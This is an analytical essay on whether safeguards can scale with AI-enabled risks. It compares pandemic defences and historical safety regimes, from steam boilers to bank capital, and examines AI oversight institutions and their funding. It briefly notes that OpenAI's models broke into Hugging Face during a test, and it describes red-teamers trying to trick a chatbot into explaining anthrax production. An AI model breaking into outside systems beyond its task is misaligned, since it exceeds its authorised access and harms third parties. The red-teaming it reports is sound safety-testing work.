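An air change means replacing or cleaning a volume of air equal to the room's. Doubling the number of air changes halves the concentration of airborne germs. Ventilation brings in outdoor air, filters remove particles, and ultraviolet light inactivates germs in the air. Far-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, barely penetrates the outer layer of skin or the surface of the eye, so lamps can shine into an occupied room if exposure stays within limits.

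In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (2022), Eadie and colleagues sprayed bacteria into a chamber that had three air changes an hour. Five far-UVC lamps had the same effect as another 184 air changes an hour. Going from 3 to 187 changes should reduce the concentration to 3/187 of its earlier level, a drop of 98.4%, and that is what they measured.

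A chamber is simpler than a school, where children also infect each other face to face or outside the classroom. In the classic school study, Wells, Wells and Wilder followed a measles epidemic in Philadelphia in 1941. About 13% of susceptible pupils caught measles in schools with ultraviolet lamps, compared with 54% in schools without them. Later school trials were much less successful, probably in part because pupils caught measles elsewhere, such as on the school bus.

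A portable filter for a classroom costs a few hundred dollars, and people can build a rough equivalent from a fan and furnace filters for less than $100. Refitting a country's large buildings would take many years. In 2023, ASHRAE, the professional body that writes many US ventilation standards, published a standard for how much clean air a building should supply during an outbreak, but owners have to follow it only where a law or building code adopts it. Far-ultraviolet lamps are on sale but still rare.

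### Vaccines in 100 days

A vaccine can give much stronger protection than a mask, and it protects people wherever they go, but it usually has to match the pathogen. An mRNA vaccine contains genetic instructions for one of the pathogen's proteins, which the body makes and learns to recognise. To target a new pathogen, developers change the instructions and keep most of the manufacturing process.

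Moderna gave a volunteer the first dose of its COVID-19 vaccine about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Britain became the first country to authorise an mRNA vaccine 326 days after the sequence was published. Trials and manufacturing took up most of that time. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates that vaccines prevented 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths in their first year, and more if unreported deaths are included.

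CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine development, wants to cut the wait for a new vaccine to 100 days. It supports prototype vaccines for families of viruses, so that developers can do much of the testing before an outbreak. US policy has partly moved away from this goal. In August 2025 the health department said it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

Even 100 days is long for a fast-spreading disease. If each case infects three others and each round of infection takes five days, 100 days is 20 rounds, and a single case would lead to 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, new cases in the last round. A real epidemic would slow down before then as it ran out of people to infect, but the vaccine would still arrive too late for most people. Other layers of protection have to hold the disease back until then.

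### How partial protection can stop an outbreak

Masks and cleaner air can do that even if neither is very effective alone. An outbreak grows when each case infects more than one other person on average, and dies out when it infects fewer. Take an invented disease in which each case infects three others. Masks cut transmission by 40% and cleaner air cuts what remains by 50%:

3 × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9

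| Protection | People infected by each case |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| Masks only | 1.8 |
| Cleaner air only | 1.5 |
| Both | 0.9 |
| Both, but masks cut transmission by only 30% | 1.05 |
| Both, but a third of infections happen at home, where people use neither | 1.6 |

With both layers, 100 cases lead to 90 in the next round, then 81, then 73. Each case that arrives from abroad leads to an average of ten cases, including itself, before the chain ends. A vaccine that takes 100 days would then arrive while most people in the country were still uninfected.

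The last two rows show how narrow the margin is. A small drop in mask-wearing is enough for the outbreak to grow again, though slowly. Infections at home matter more, because each case still infects one person there, in addition to 0.6 people elsewhere. To stop the outbreak, households would have to cut transmission at home by more than 60%, by isolating the sick person or running a filter. For a disease as infectious as measles, where each case might infect 15 others, the same two layers would only reduce that number to 4.5.

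### Protection that doesn't depend on the pathogen

A filter catches particles because of their physical properties, whatever genes they carry. If AI increased the number of pathogens an attacker could make from five to 50, vaccine developers might need up to ten times as many vaccines, although prototypes for whole virus families would reduce the work. Building owners could keep the same filters, and they don't have to wait for scientists to identify the threat. Altering a virus to escape a vaccine also doesn't help it get past a filter. General measures like filtration, which work against many pathogens, are therefore more likely to keep pace with AI. They are also easier to justify to taxpayers, since cleaner air can reduce influenza and colds in years without an attack.

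The protection lasts only while people maintain it. Filters clog, lamps weaken and respirator straps degrade, and a building manager may not notice because the room looks the same. People also get tired of wearing masks, especially if the danger seems to have passed. Cleaner air protects two people talking face to face less than it protects people across the room, and it doesn't protect anyone from a disease that spreads through food, water, insects or sexual contact.

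It also does nothing for crops. Anthropic's system card describes an exercise in which five teams, each pairing biologists with AI specialists, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered fungus that attacks rice. Only two teams included a specialist in plant disease, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which ones. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task said it would have been impossible without the model. AI may therefore help defenders with threats that need a specific response, though farmers would still have to wait for breeders to develop resistant rice, test it and produce enough seed.

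## How did safeguards keep pace with other dangerous technologies?

Masks, cleaner air and fast vaccines have never been tested in an engineered pandemic, so estimates of how well they would work rely on experiments and data from milder diseases. Older technologies have longer records. Six of them can be compared by how fast their use or power grew, what the safeguard was, what made the safeguard grow too, and how the harm per unit of use changed.

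If people travel ten times as far, each mile has to become ten times safer just to keep the number of deaths level.

### Steam boilers

Early boilers ran at low pressure and seldom exploded. After 1800, engineers began to use much higher pressures. Recorded deaths from explosions in Britain rose from 28 in the 1820s to 209 in the 1840s and 710 in the 1860s, according to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. Better records explain part of the increase, but from about 1840 deaths also rose faster than the horsepower of stationary engines. Some operators put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure. A factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers with four storeys of workers above him.

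Steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries provide a better measure, because historians have estimated how far people travelled on them. These averages come from the yearly figures in Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*:

| Period | Person-miles a year | Deaths a year from explosions | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 90 million | 18 | 196 |
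| 1845–52 | 1.5 billion | 149 | 99 |
| 1853–60 | 2.6 billion | 72 | 28 |

Between the first two periods, the risk of death per mile halved, but people travelled 17 times as many miles in total, so more than eight times as many died. Deaths fell only after 1852, while traffic continued to grow.

Congress had passed a safety law in 1838, but Langlois and colleagues find that it had no measurable effect. Boat owners paid the inspector $5 a visit, which was his only income from the work, and the law didn't say what he should check. A second law in 1852 made the government pay the inspectors. It also required locked safety valves and a yearly test in which inspectors filled each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Over the next eight years, explosions per mile were about 63% below the earlier trend. Some of this improvement may have come from pumps that boats had recently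 adopted, which kept water flowing into the boiler while a boat was docked, when most explosions happened.

For boilers on land, private companies did much of the inspecting. Manufacturers in Manchester founded an inspection association in 1855 that accepted no liability if a boiler burst. Insurers took much of its business by offering inspection and insurance together, and in 1864 the association had to start guaranteeing the boilers it passed. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the idea to the United States in 1866. Fitch reports in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (about 1916) that inspection used about half of the premiums. In 1915 inspectors found about 179,000 defects, 22,000 of them dangerous. An insurer that finds a cracked plate avoids a claim and also protects the people who work beside the boiler.

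Engineers gradually turned this experience into rules. An explosion and fire in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, and the state adopted a boiler law two years later. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published its first national code in 1915, which filled 114 small pages. By 2001 the code had grown to over 16,000 pages, and ASME had more than 800 volunteers working on it. In 1880, 170 boilers exploded in the United States and killed 259 people, according to the insurer's records in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. In the ten years from 1992, boilers and other pressure vessels killed 127 people across North America, according to ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports*.

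Money for boiler inspection didn't automatically grow with the danger. Fitch notes that insurers charged by the boiler, so a factory that replaced three small boilers with one large one could cut its premium by two thirds even though the hazard had probably increased. Insurers had to redesign their rates. The National Board, which coordinates American boiler inspectors, originally charged manufacturers 25 cents to register a five-horsepower boiler and $2 for a 500-horsepower one, only eight times the fee for a hundred times the power.

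### Passenger aviation

Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019, according to World Bank figures. MIT News' *Study* reports that over roughly the same period, the chance of dying on a flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings (1968–77) to 1 in 13.7 million (2018–22). With 4.5 billion boardings a year, that reduces expected deaths from almost 13,000 to about 330, fewer than in 1970 despite 14 times the traffic.

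Arnold Barnett, who led the research, credits better equipment, training and the work of regulators and investigators. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but doesn't certify aircraft, so it can criticise the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), without criticising its own decisions. Much of the FAA's money comes from taxes on tickets and fuel, which raise more as traffic grows.

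Pilots also report mistakes that did no harm. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of such incidents for the FAA. NASA can't punish pilots, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid an FAA penalty. Boiler engineers had used a similar approach a century earlier, when Marten left out the names of the firms involved in explosions from *On Steam Boiler Explosions and their Records*.

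Deaths vary a great deal from year to year. ICAO (2025), the UN aviation agency, counted 72 in 2023 and 296 in 2024. For 2025, AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* gives 394, although the overall accident rate fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights. IATA, the airlines' association, counts eight fatal accidents in 2025, while ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* counts four. These differences are much too small to explain the fall over five decades, but that fall has been uneven across countries. In 2018–22, passengers in the countries with the weakest records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as passengers in those with the strongest.

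### When the manufacturer checks its own work

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases a faulty reading from a single sensor caused new flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly.

US law lets the FAA delegate much of its certification work to the manufacturer's employees. This makes review capacity easy to expand, because a company that designs more aircraft pays for more reviewers. But those reviewers depend on the company for their careers. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that the arrangement had created conflicts of interest and that the FAA had failed to oversee Boeing properly. The committee obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated reviewers who replied reported undue pressure.

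The system for learning from accidents also failed to prevent the second crash. After the first, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the design. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the fleet only after the second crash, and the grounding lasted 20 months.

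St Louis had a similar arrangement for boilers, requiring companies to have a licensed engineer on site rather than undergo periodic inspections, according to Claims Journal's *Experts Question Missouri City's Boiler Standards After Blast* (2017). A city spokeswoman said the engineers constantly inspected the boilers, but the engineers worked for the boilers' owner. In 2017 a corroded steam vessel exploded at one such company and killed four people.

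### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States had about 300 nuclear weapons in 1950 and 31,255 in 1967, according to declassified government figures. One safeguard is a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming the weapon.

Locks on nuclear weapons spread by political order because nobody's revenue depended on them. In 1960 members of Congress visited bases in Europe and found a single American sentry guarding allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in 1962. Coded controls reached strategic bombers and land-based missiles years later, and submarine missiles only in the 1990s. Officers feared that a lost code or a broken link to headquarters would leave them unable to fire in a war. Their reluctance is understandable because they would be blamed if a weapon failed to fire, while everybody would benefit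 from preventing an unauthorised launch.

Nobody is known to have detonated a nuclear weapon without authorization, but so few people have had the chance to try that this is only weak evidence that the locks work. The record of accidents is a little more informative about the weapons' other safety devices. The Defense Department has listed 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. If each accident had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none of the 32 caused one. The record therefore can't rule out a risk that most people would find alarming. The evidence is weaker still because some of the weapons were incomplete and couldn't have produced a nuclear explosion.

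### Drug review in the United States

Americans spent about $40 billion on prescription drugs in 1990 and about $450 billion in 2023, before adjusting for inflation. Companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug. By the late 1980s the FDA had too few reviewers, and patients and companies complained about delays.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications. The fee for a full application began at $100,000 and reached about $4.3 million by 2025. The FDA's total fee revenue rises with inflation and the agency's workload. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the number of reviewers and support staff had grown by 77% in eight years. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

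Fees now pay for about two thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, and the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry every five years. Critics worry about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so it isn't directly buying approval. The accountability office found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose from 3.10% in the eight years before fees to 3.47% in the eight years after, a difference of very few drugs. A more worrying 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the data.

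The clearest weakness was that, for the first ten years, the FDA could spend the fees on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring drugs already on sale. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. About 20 million Americans had taken it. Congress loosened the restriction in 2002 and again in 2007.

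### Bank capital

A bank's capital is the money from its owners, which absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. Basel I, a 1988 international agreement, required banks to have capital worth at least 8% of their assets, with safer assets counting for less. This safeguard grows automatically, because a bank that doubles its lending has to double its capital.

Banks responded by moving assets into separate companies, where the rule hardly applied. A bank needed $8 of capital to hold $100 of ordinary corporate loans. It could instead transfer the loans to a company that borrowed for a few weeks at a time, and promise to repay that company's lenders if necessary. If the promise lasted less than a year, US rules from 2004 required only 80 cents of capital. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez describe this in *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (2013). The short-term debt of such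 companies roughly doubled to $1.3 trillion between early 2004 and July 2007. When lenders refused to renew it, the banks bore most of the losses and had set aside too little capital for them.

By June 2007, lending of this general kind, outside traditional banks, was larger than traditional banking. A 2010 study at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put its liabilities at nearly $22 trillion, compared with about $14 trillion for traditional banks.

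No American bank failed in 2005 or 2006, but 465 failed between 2008 and 2012. Just before the crisis, the recent record would have suggested that capital requirements were working unusually well. Regulators have since raised those requirements and added a minimum that doesn't depend on how safe a bank's assets are judged to be. But about half of the world's financial assets are now held outside banks, where these rules mostly don't apply.

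### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and has nearly 190 member states. It bans the development and possession of biological weapons, but no inspectors check whether members comply. Negotiators spent six years on an inspection system before the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would put trade secrets at risk.

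The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992. For 13 years, the false explanation hid evidence of the programme and lessons about containment that other laboratories could have used.

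The Biological Weapons Convention's permanent staff has grown from three people to four, while reading a genome has become about a million times cheaper. The organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons has about 500 staff, and by 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining the ban. Inspecting for biological weapons is also harder, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment. Sandberg thinks the strong taboo against biological weapons still limits their spread. Known biological attacks have killed few people, but that is little evidence about the risk of a very large one.

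### What the successes share

Boilers and aviation are the clear successes. Drug review is a partial one, since its capacity grew but its effect on safety is uncertain.

| Case | Is harm visible and counted? | Are there frequent small accidents? | Who pays for failure? | Does funding follow activity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Yes | Yes | Insurers | Roughly |
| Aviation | Yes | Yes | Airlines, makers and their insurers | Largely |
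| Drug review | Partly | Yes | Drug companies, if patients sue | Yes |
| Bank capital | Badly before 2008 | Few | Owners, but governments rescue large banks | Capital does, inside the rules |
| Nuclear locks | In secret | Few | Nobody directly | No |
| Biological weapons treaty | Hardly | Few, and hidden | Nobody directly | No |

Counting accidents can show whether a safeguard works. If a technology causes 100 accidents a year and a new rule halves them, the drop is clear within a year or two. But if it causes one accident every 50 years on average, there is a 67% chance of 20 years without an accident even if safety doesn't improve.

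The public also reacts to whether deaths happen all at once, not just to how many there are. Congress passed the 1838 steamboat law after a single explosion near Cincinnati killed 151 people. In Britain, where deaths were spread across many workplaces, Parliament had still not required inspections decades later.

Making someone pay for failures encourages safety only if the payment is large enough to matter to them. Some British boiler owners insured their boilers for only about £100 to get a cheap inspection, and insurers with so little at stake sometimes didn't inspect. A boiler-maker told a parliamentary committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion," and most injured workers had little chance of winning compensation.

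### How far can six cases be trusted?

Six cases are too few to show which of the four features are necessary. The successes have nearly all of them and the failures have few, so the effect of one feature can't be separated from the rest. Well-known successes are also more likely to come to mind than safeguards that never developed. Asbestos is a useful check because it wasn't one of the six, and it fits the pattern. It causes disease decades after exposure, so people didn't see the harm accumulate, and governments acted very late.

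Serious accidents at nuclear power plants are rare, but American operators improved their safety record after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They set up an institute to inspect each other's plants and share reports of small faults. By law, a major accident at one plant can also cost all the others money. Safety may therefore improve without frequent accidents if operators study minor failures and have a financial reason to care about them.

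The starting date can also determine whether a case looks like a success. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a post on the newsletter AI Resilience, points out that road deaths fell from about 1970 while the number of vehicles kept growing. In the United States, deaths per mile fell by about 70% between the mid-1920s and 1967. But people drove so much more that yearly deaths more than doubled, so anyone making the same comparison in 1967 would have counted cars as a failure.

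Safeguards can also get credit for improvements that had other causes. In 1870 insurers and associations inspected fewer than a fifth of Britain's boilers, and the owners who paid for inspection were probably the careful ones. Deaths from boilers then began to fall while inspection was still voluntary. Bartrip suggests that better steel and riveting may have contributed, along with inspection, medical care and a new law on employers' liability. Airline audits raise the same problem. Airlines that pass the industry's main safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for the others, according to IATA (2026). Some of that gap must exist because safer airlines pass more easily.

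The hardest bias to correct is that every case comes from a society that survived. If a technology had ended civilisation, nobody would be left to include it in a comparison. The record therefore makes dangerous technologies look more manageable than they may be.

### Which of these features does AI have?

Long before today's AI, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson compared software to high-pressure steam engines in a paper quoted in *Steam coming out of your subroutines?*. She argued that software engineers could learn from the mistakes made with steam engines instead of repeating them. How well the comparison fits AI depends on the type of harm.

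Cyberattacks come closest to the boiler case because they are frequent, most are survivable, and security researchers keep public records of software flaws. The similarity is weakest in who pays for the damage. Software licences usually exclude most liability, so a hospital bears much of the cost of a flaw in a program it bought. New EU product liability rules cover software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026, but they compensate individuals, not businesses or hospitals. When AI finds more flaws, the volunteers who maintain open-source software receive more reports without receiving more money.

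People can also learn from everyday errors by AI systems, if somebody checks for them. Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness.

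AI-assisted biological attacks lack almost all of these features. Small attacks are rare, investigators may never learn whether an attacker used AI, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

Since January 2026 California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents involving their most advanced models to the state, usually within 15 days, and from 2027 the state must publish anonymised summaries. These counts will need to be compared with how much people use AI, because the same number of incidents in a year could mean that AI is getting safer or more dangerous. Funding for oversight mostly doesn't grow with AI use yet, although governments could copy the fees and insurance that worked for other dangerous technologies.

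### Could people learn from disasters they can't survive?

All the successful safeguards developed through accidents that society could survive. The worst boiler disaster, the explosion of the steamboat *Sultana* in 1865, killed more than 1,800 people, according to Munich Re. The worst aviation accident killed 583. Engineers could study the wreckage and change the next design. They also had time, since more than a century passed between the first high-pressure boilers and ASME's code. An engineered pandemic might kill millions before anyone learned from it, and AI may change too much between accidents for the lessons to stay useful.

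This objection is right about the worst outcomes, but it overstates how much engineers depended on disasters. Boiler inspectors learned from thousands of cracked plates that never burst. *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (National Board, 1997) recommends recording violations found in routine inspections so that officials can act before an accident. Researchers can also cause failures on purpose. In the 1830s the US government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate boilers, and its team blew some up in a quarry. The team disproved a popular theory that boilers exploded because the water inside turned into hydrogen. But few people on the rivers knew about the findings until 1849, when the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of long extracts.

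Testing AI models before release is the modern equivalent of testing in the quarry. Such tests help most when a disaster would have the same causes as failures that people can study. For example, the pilots who misunderstood an instruction but missed the mountain had exposed the mistake that would kill the next crew. Attacks are harder to predict because an attacker can look for a method that the defenders haven't tested.

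Narayanan and Kapoor think there will be time to learn, because most of the risk comes from putting AI to use and organisations adopt it slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies had to make each round of road testing safe before expanding it. This is a good reason to expect gradual learning in hospitals, transport and other fields where users want to avoid accidents. It offers little reassurance about criminals, who won't wait for evidence that a system is safe before using it. It also doesn't cover harm during development, such as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

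How fast safeguards must improve also depends on how fast use grows. Aviation became about twice as safe every ten years, which was enough because traffic took longer than that to double. If use of a risky AI capability doubled every year, each use would have to become twice as safe every year to keep total harm level, which is ten times aviation's pace.

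## Can public institutions grow fast enough to oversee AI?

Boilers and aircraft became safer partly because there were enough inspectors and investigators to examine them. To oversee AI, a government also needs skilled staff, money to pay them, legal authority over developers, information about their models, and the ability to decide quickly. An institution's protective capacity (the volume of threats it can find, judge and deal with in a given time) depends mostly on whichever of these it lacks most, so even a hundred excellent testers achieve little if a company won't let them see its model.

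### Testers without powers

The UK AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how four of the institute's experts tried to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax and had a custom algorithm to use after it refused. The institute's website lists more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders include people who previously worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British intelligence agency GCHQ.

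Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small centre within NIST, the federal standards agency. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but many of them promote AI research and adoption rather than oversee developers.

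| | UK institute | US centre | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Money for roughly 30 to 40 technical staff | Over 125 people in 2025, in all roles |
| Yearly money | About $80 million | $10 million, plus a temporary loan | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Can it demand information? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it fine a developer? | No | No | The Commission can, up to 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

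Britain and the United States depend on companies to cooperate voluntarily. In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, a week after a government update on AI listed no bill on frontier models. The EU can compel developers to answer questions, but it needs staff who can judge whether the answers are correct.

### How much money would be enough?

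The US centre receives about an eighth as much funding as the UK institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Developers spend far more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is about $83 million an hour, enough to cover the UK institute's budget for a year. But most of this money pays for data centres, and testing a model costs far less than building one, so we can't infer from the comparison how much oversight would be enough.

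IFP listed the tasks the US government has given its centre and estimated the cost of each. It allowed about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads, and estimated that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything. A basic version that runs the main tests and sets simple standards would need $26 million. IFP put the centre's funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, including part of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

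IFP also claims that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of government spending. That looks too high. US federal spending is roughly four times British public spending, so a British budget of $80 million would scale up to about $320 million. IFP's task-based estimate is more useful than either figure because it shows what each extra sum would buy.

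The Trump administration has asked for something close to IFP's basic version. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the fiscal 2027 request for the centre at $28 million, up from a base of $11 million. The same request would nevertheless cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. But Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October (The Vanguard USA, *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*, 2026), and in November the centre's allocation was still $10 million.

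Britain is adding money faster. Its October 2026 budget included an additional £120 million for the institute, £165 million for a biosecurity initiative and £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Spread over three years, the £120 million would give the institute an extra £40 million a year. It would still have to compete with AI companies for staff.

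### An office can lose capacity too

An institution can have money and still stop working well. According to ABC News, the US centre's director was hired and fired within days in April 2026. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

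In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said the move was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department, the centre's parent department. Being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, but critics fear that officials will alter or withhold findings that embarrass the AI industry. Without published results, outsiders can't easily check whether this is happening.

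The administration can currently rename the centre or change its purpose without asking Congress. A law could make the centre harder to weaken, and in June a House committee advanced a bill that would establish it in statute (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

Even a well-run agency can lack information. IFP reports that weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos to selected organisations, the US agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to the model. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve had already called bank chiefs to a hurried meeting about it. IFP argues that officials shouldn't have been surprised after more than a year of warnings.

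Testing models before release also covers less of the danger than it used to. Goemans and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text for its reasoning. Testers therefore have to ask what a particular attacker with a given budget and amount of time could get out of a model. The answer changes whenever somebody publishes a better tool, so an institute can't test each model just once. Its workload grows with both the number of models and the number of ways people use them.

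### What happens between a law and its first inspection

Illinois adopted a law in July 2026 that requires audits of AI developers, but the audits don't begin until 2028, about 18 months later. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, that is four and a half doublings:

2^(18/4) ≈ 22.6

If AI models could handle 16-hour tasks when the governor signed the law, their successors would handle tasks that take about nine working weeks by the time the first audits begin. The table shows the same calculation for other laws. Each gap starts on the date the law was signed, except the EU's, which starts on the date the AI Act came into force.

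| Law | Duties begin | Gap | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's incident-reporting law, September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months | 1.7-fold |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 months | 8-fold |
| Illinois' audit law, July 2026 | 2028 | About 18 months | Over 22-fold |
| EU duties for high-risk AI, August 2024, as first planned | August 2026 | 24 months | 64-fold |
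| The same EU duties after a delay | December 2027 | 40 months | About 1,000-fold |

These figures measure pace rather than risk, and nobody knows whether the trend will last for 40 months. A law can also remain useful as models improve. One that requires an audit of each developer's newest models will still apply in 2028, though the methods auditors learned in 2026 may no longer reveal much about those models.

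California could move quickly because companies already knew about their own incidents and only had to report them. Audits take longer to set up because few people are qualified to examine a frontier model. If Illinois had demanded audits within three months, it might have repeated the mistake of the 1838 steamboat law, which required inspections without specifying what inspectors should check. Some of the delay is therefore preparation, but only if somebody uses the time to train auditors and develop tests.

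### Europe's delay and its new powers

The EU classes AI systems as high-risk if they are used for purposes such as recruitment, credit decisions or marking exams. Their developers were supposed to meet new requirements from 2 August 2026. An amending law moved the date to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

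One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. These standards translate a legal requirement, such as adequate human oversight, into things an engineer can build and an inspector can check. EU lawmakers had the authority to set a date for the rules, but they hadn't made sure that the committees writing the standards could meet it. Without the standards, companies would have had to guess what compliance meant.

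The delay didn't apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers have had duties under EU law since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines. A company with worldwide sales of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million.

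These powers do not appear to have led to any fine in their first four months, which is unsurprising given the EU's record with the Digital Services Act. That law began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023, and the Commission imposed its first fine under it, €120 million on X, in December 2025. At the same pace, the first fine for an AI developer would come in late 2028. Enforcement can work without fines, since a company may change its behaviour after a private request for documents. But if a decision takes more than two years, few people may still be using the model it concerns.

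### Measuring whether a country is ready

Testing an AI model gives little information about how much harm the model would do in a particular country. The same hacking tool is more dangerous where hospitals run old software and have no backups. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure these differences.

They divide readiness into three parts. Vulnerability means the background conditions that make a society easier to harm. Coping capacity covers the resources that help people respond and recover immediately after an attack. Adaptive capacity covers policies that lower the likelihood or severity of harm over the longer term. None of these can be observed directly, so an assessor chooses indicators that stand in for them:

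| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services | Population density and general health |
| Coping capacity | How many users install patches | Stockpiles of treatments |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future security staff | Screening of DNA orders |

Governments could use the results to decide where to spend money first, and developers could use them to apply stricter safeguards in poorly defended countries, for example by making a model refuse more hacking requests there.

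Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia, using public data. They found weaknesses in several areas, including medical stockpiles, screening of orders for hazardous materials, and security practices in government offices. But they couldn't say whether Australia was well prepared overall, because nobody has defined how much preparation is enough. For example, if 60% of organisations install urgent patches within two weeks, that may be better than in a neighbouring country but still leave thousands of organisations easy to attack.

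Some indicators are also rough substitutes for what matters. The framework suggests estimating how many cybersecurity professionals a country has by counting its users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, although most programmers don't work in security. Up-to-date data was also often hard to find. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, a two-year-old indicator describes a country's defences as they were six doublings ago.

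The biological part of the Australian trial drew on the Global Health Security Index. In 2019 the index ranked the United States first and Britain second for pandemic preparedness, but both then had many COVID-19 deaths. Later research that adjusted for age and unreported deaths found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths. Such an index can therefore be informative overall but badly wrong about individual countries. It is easier to measure whether a government has a plan and a stockpile than whether officials will use them well.

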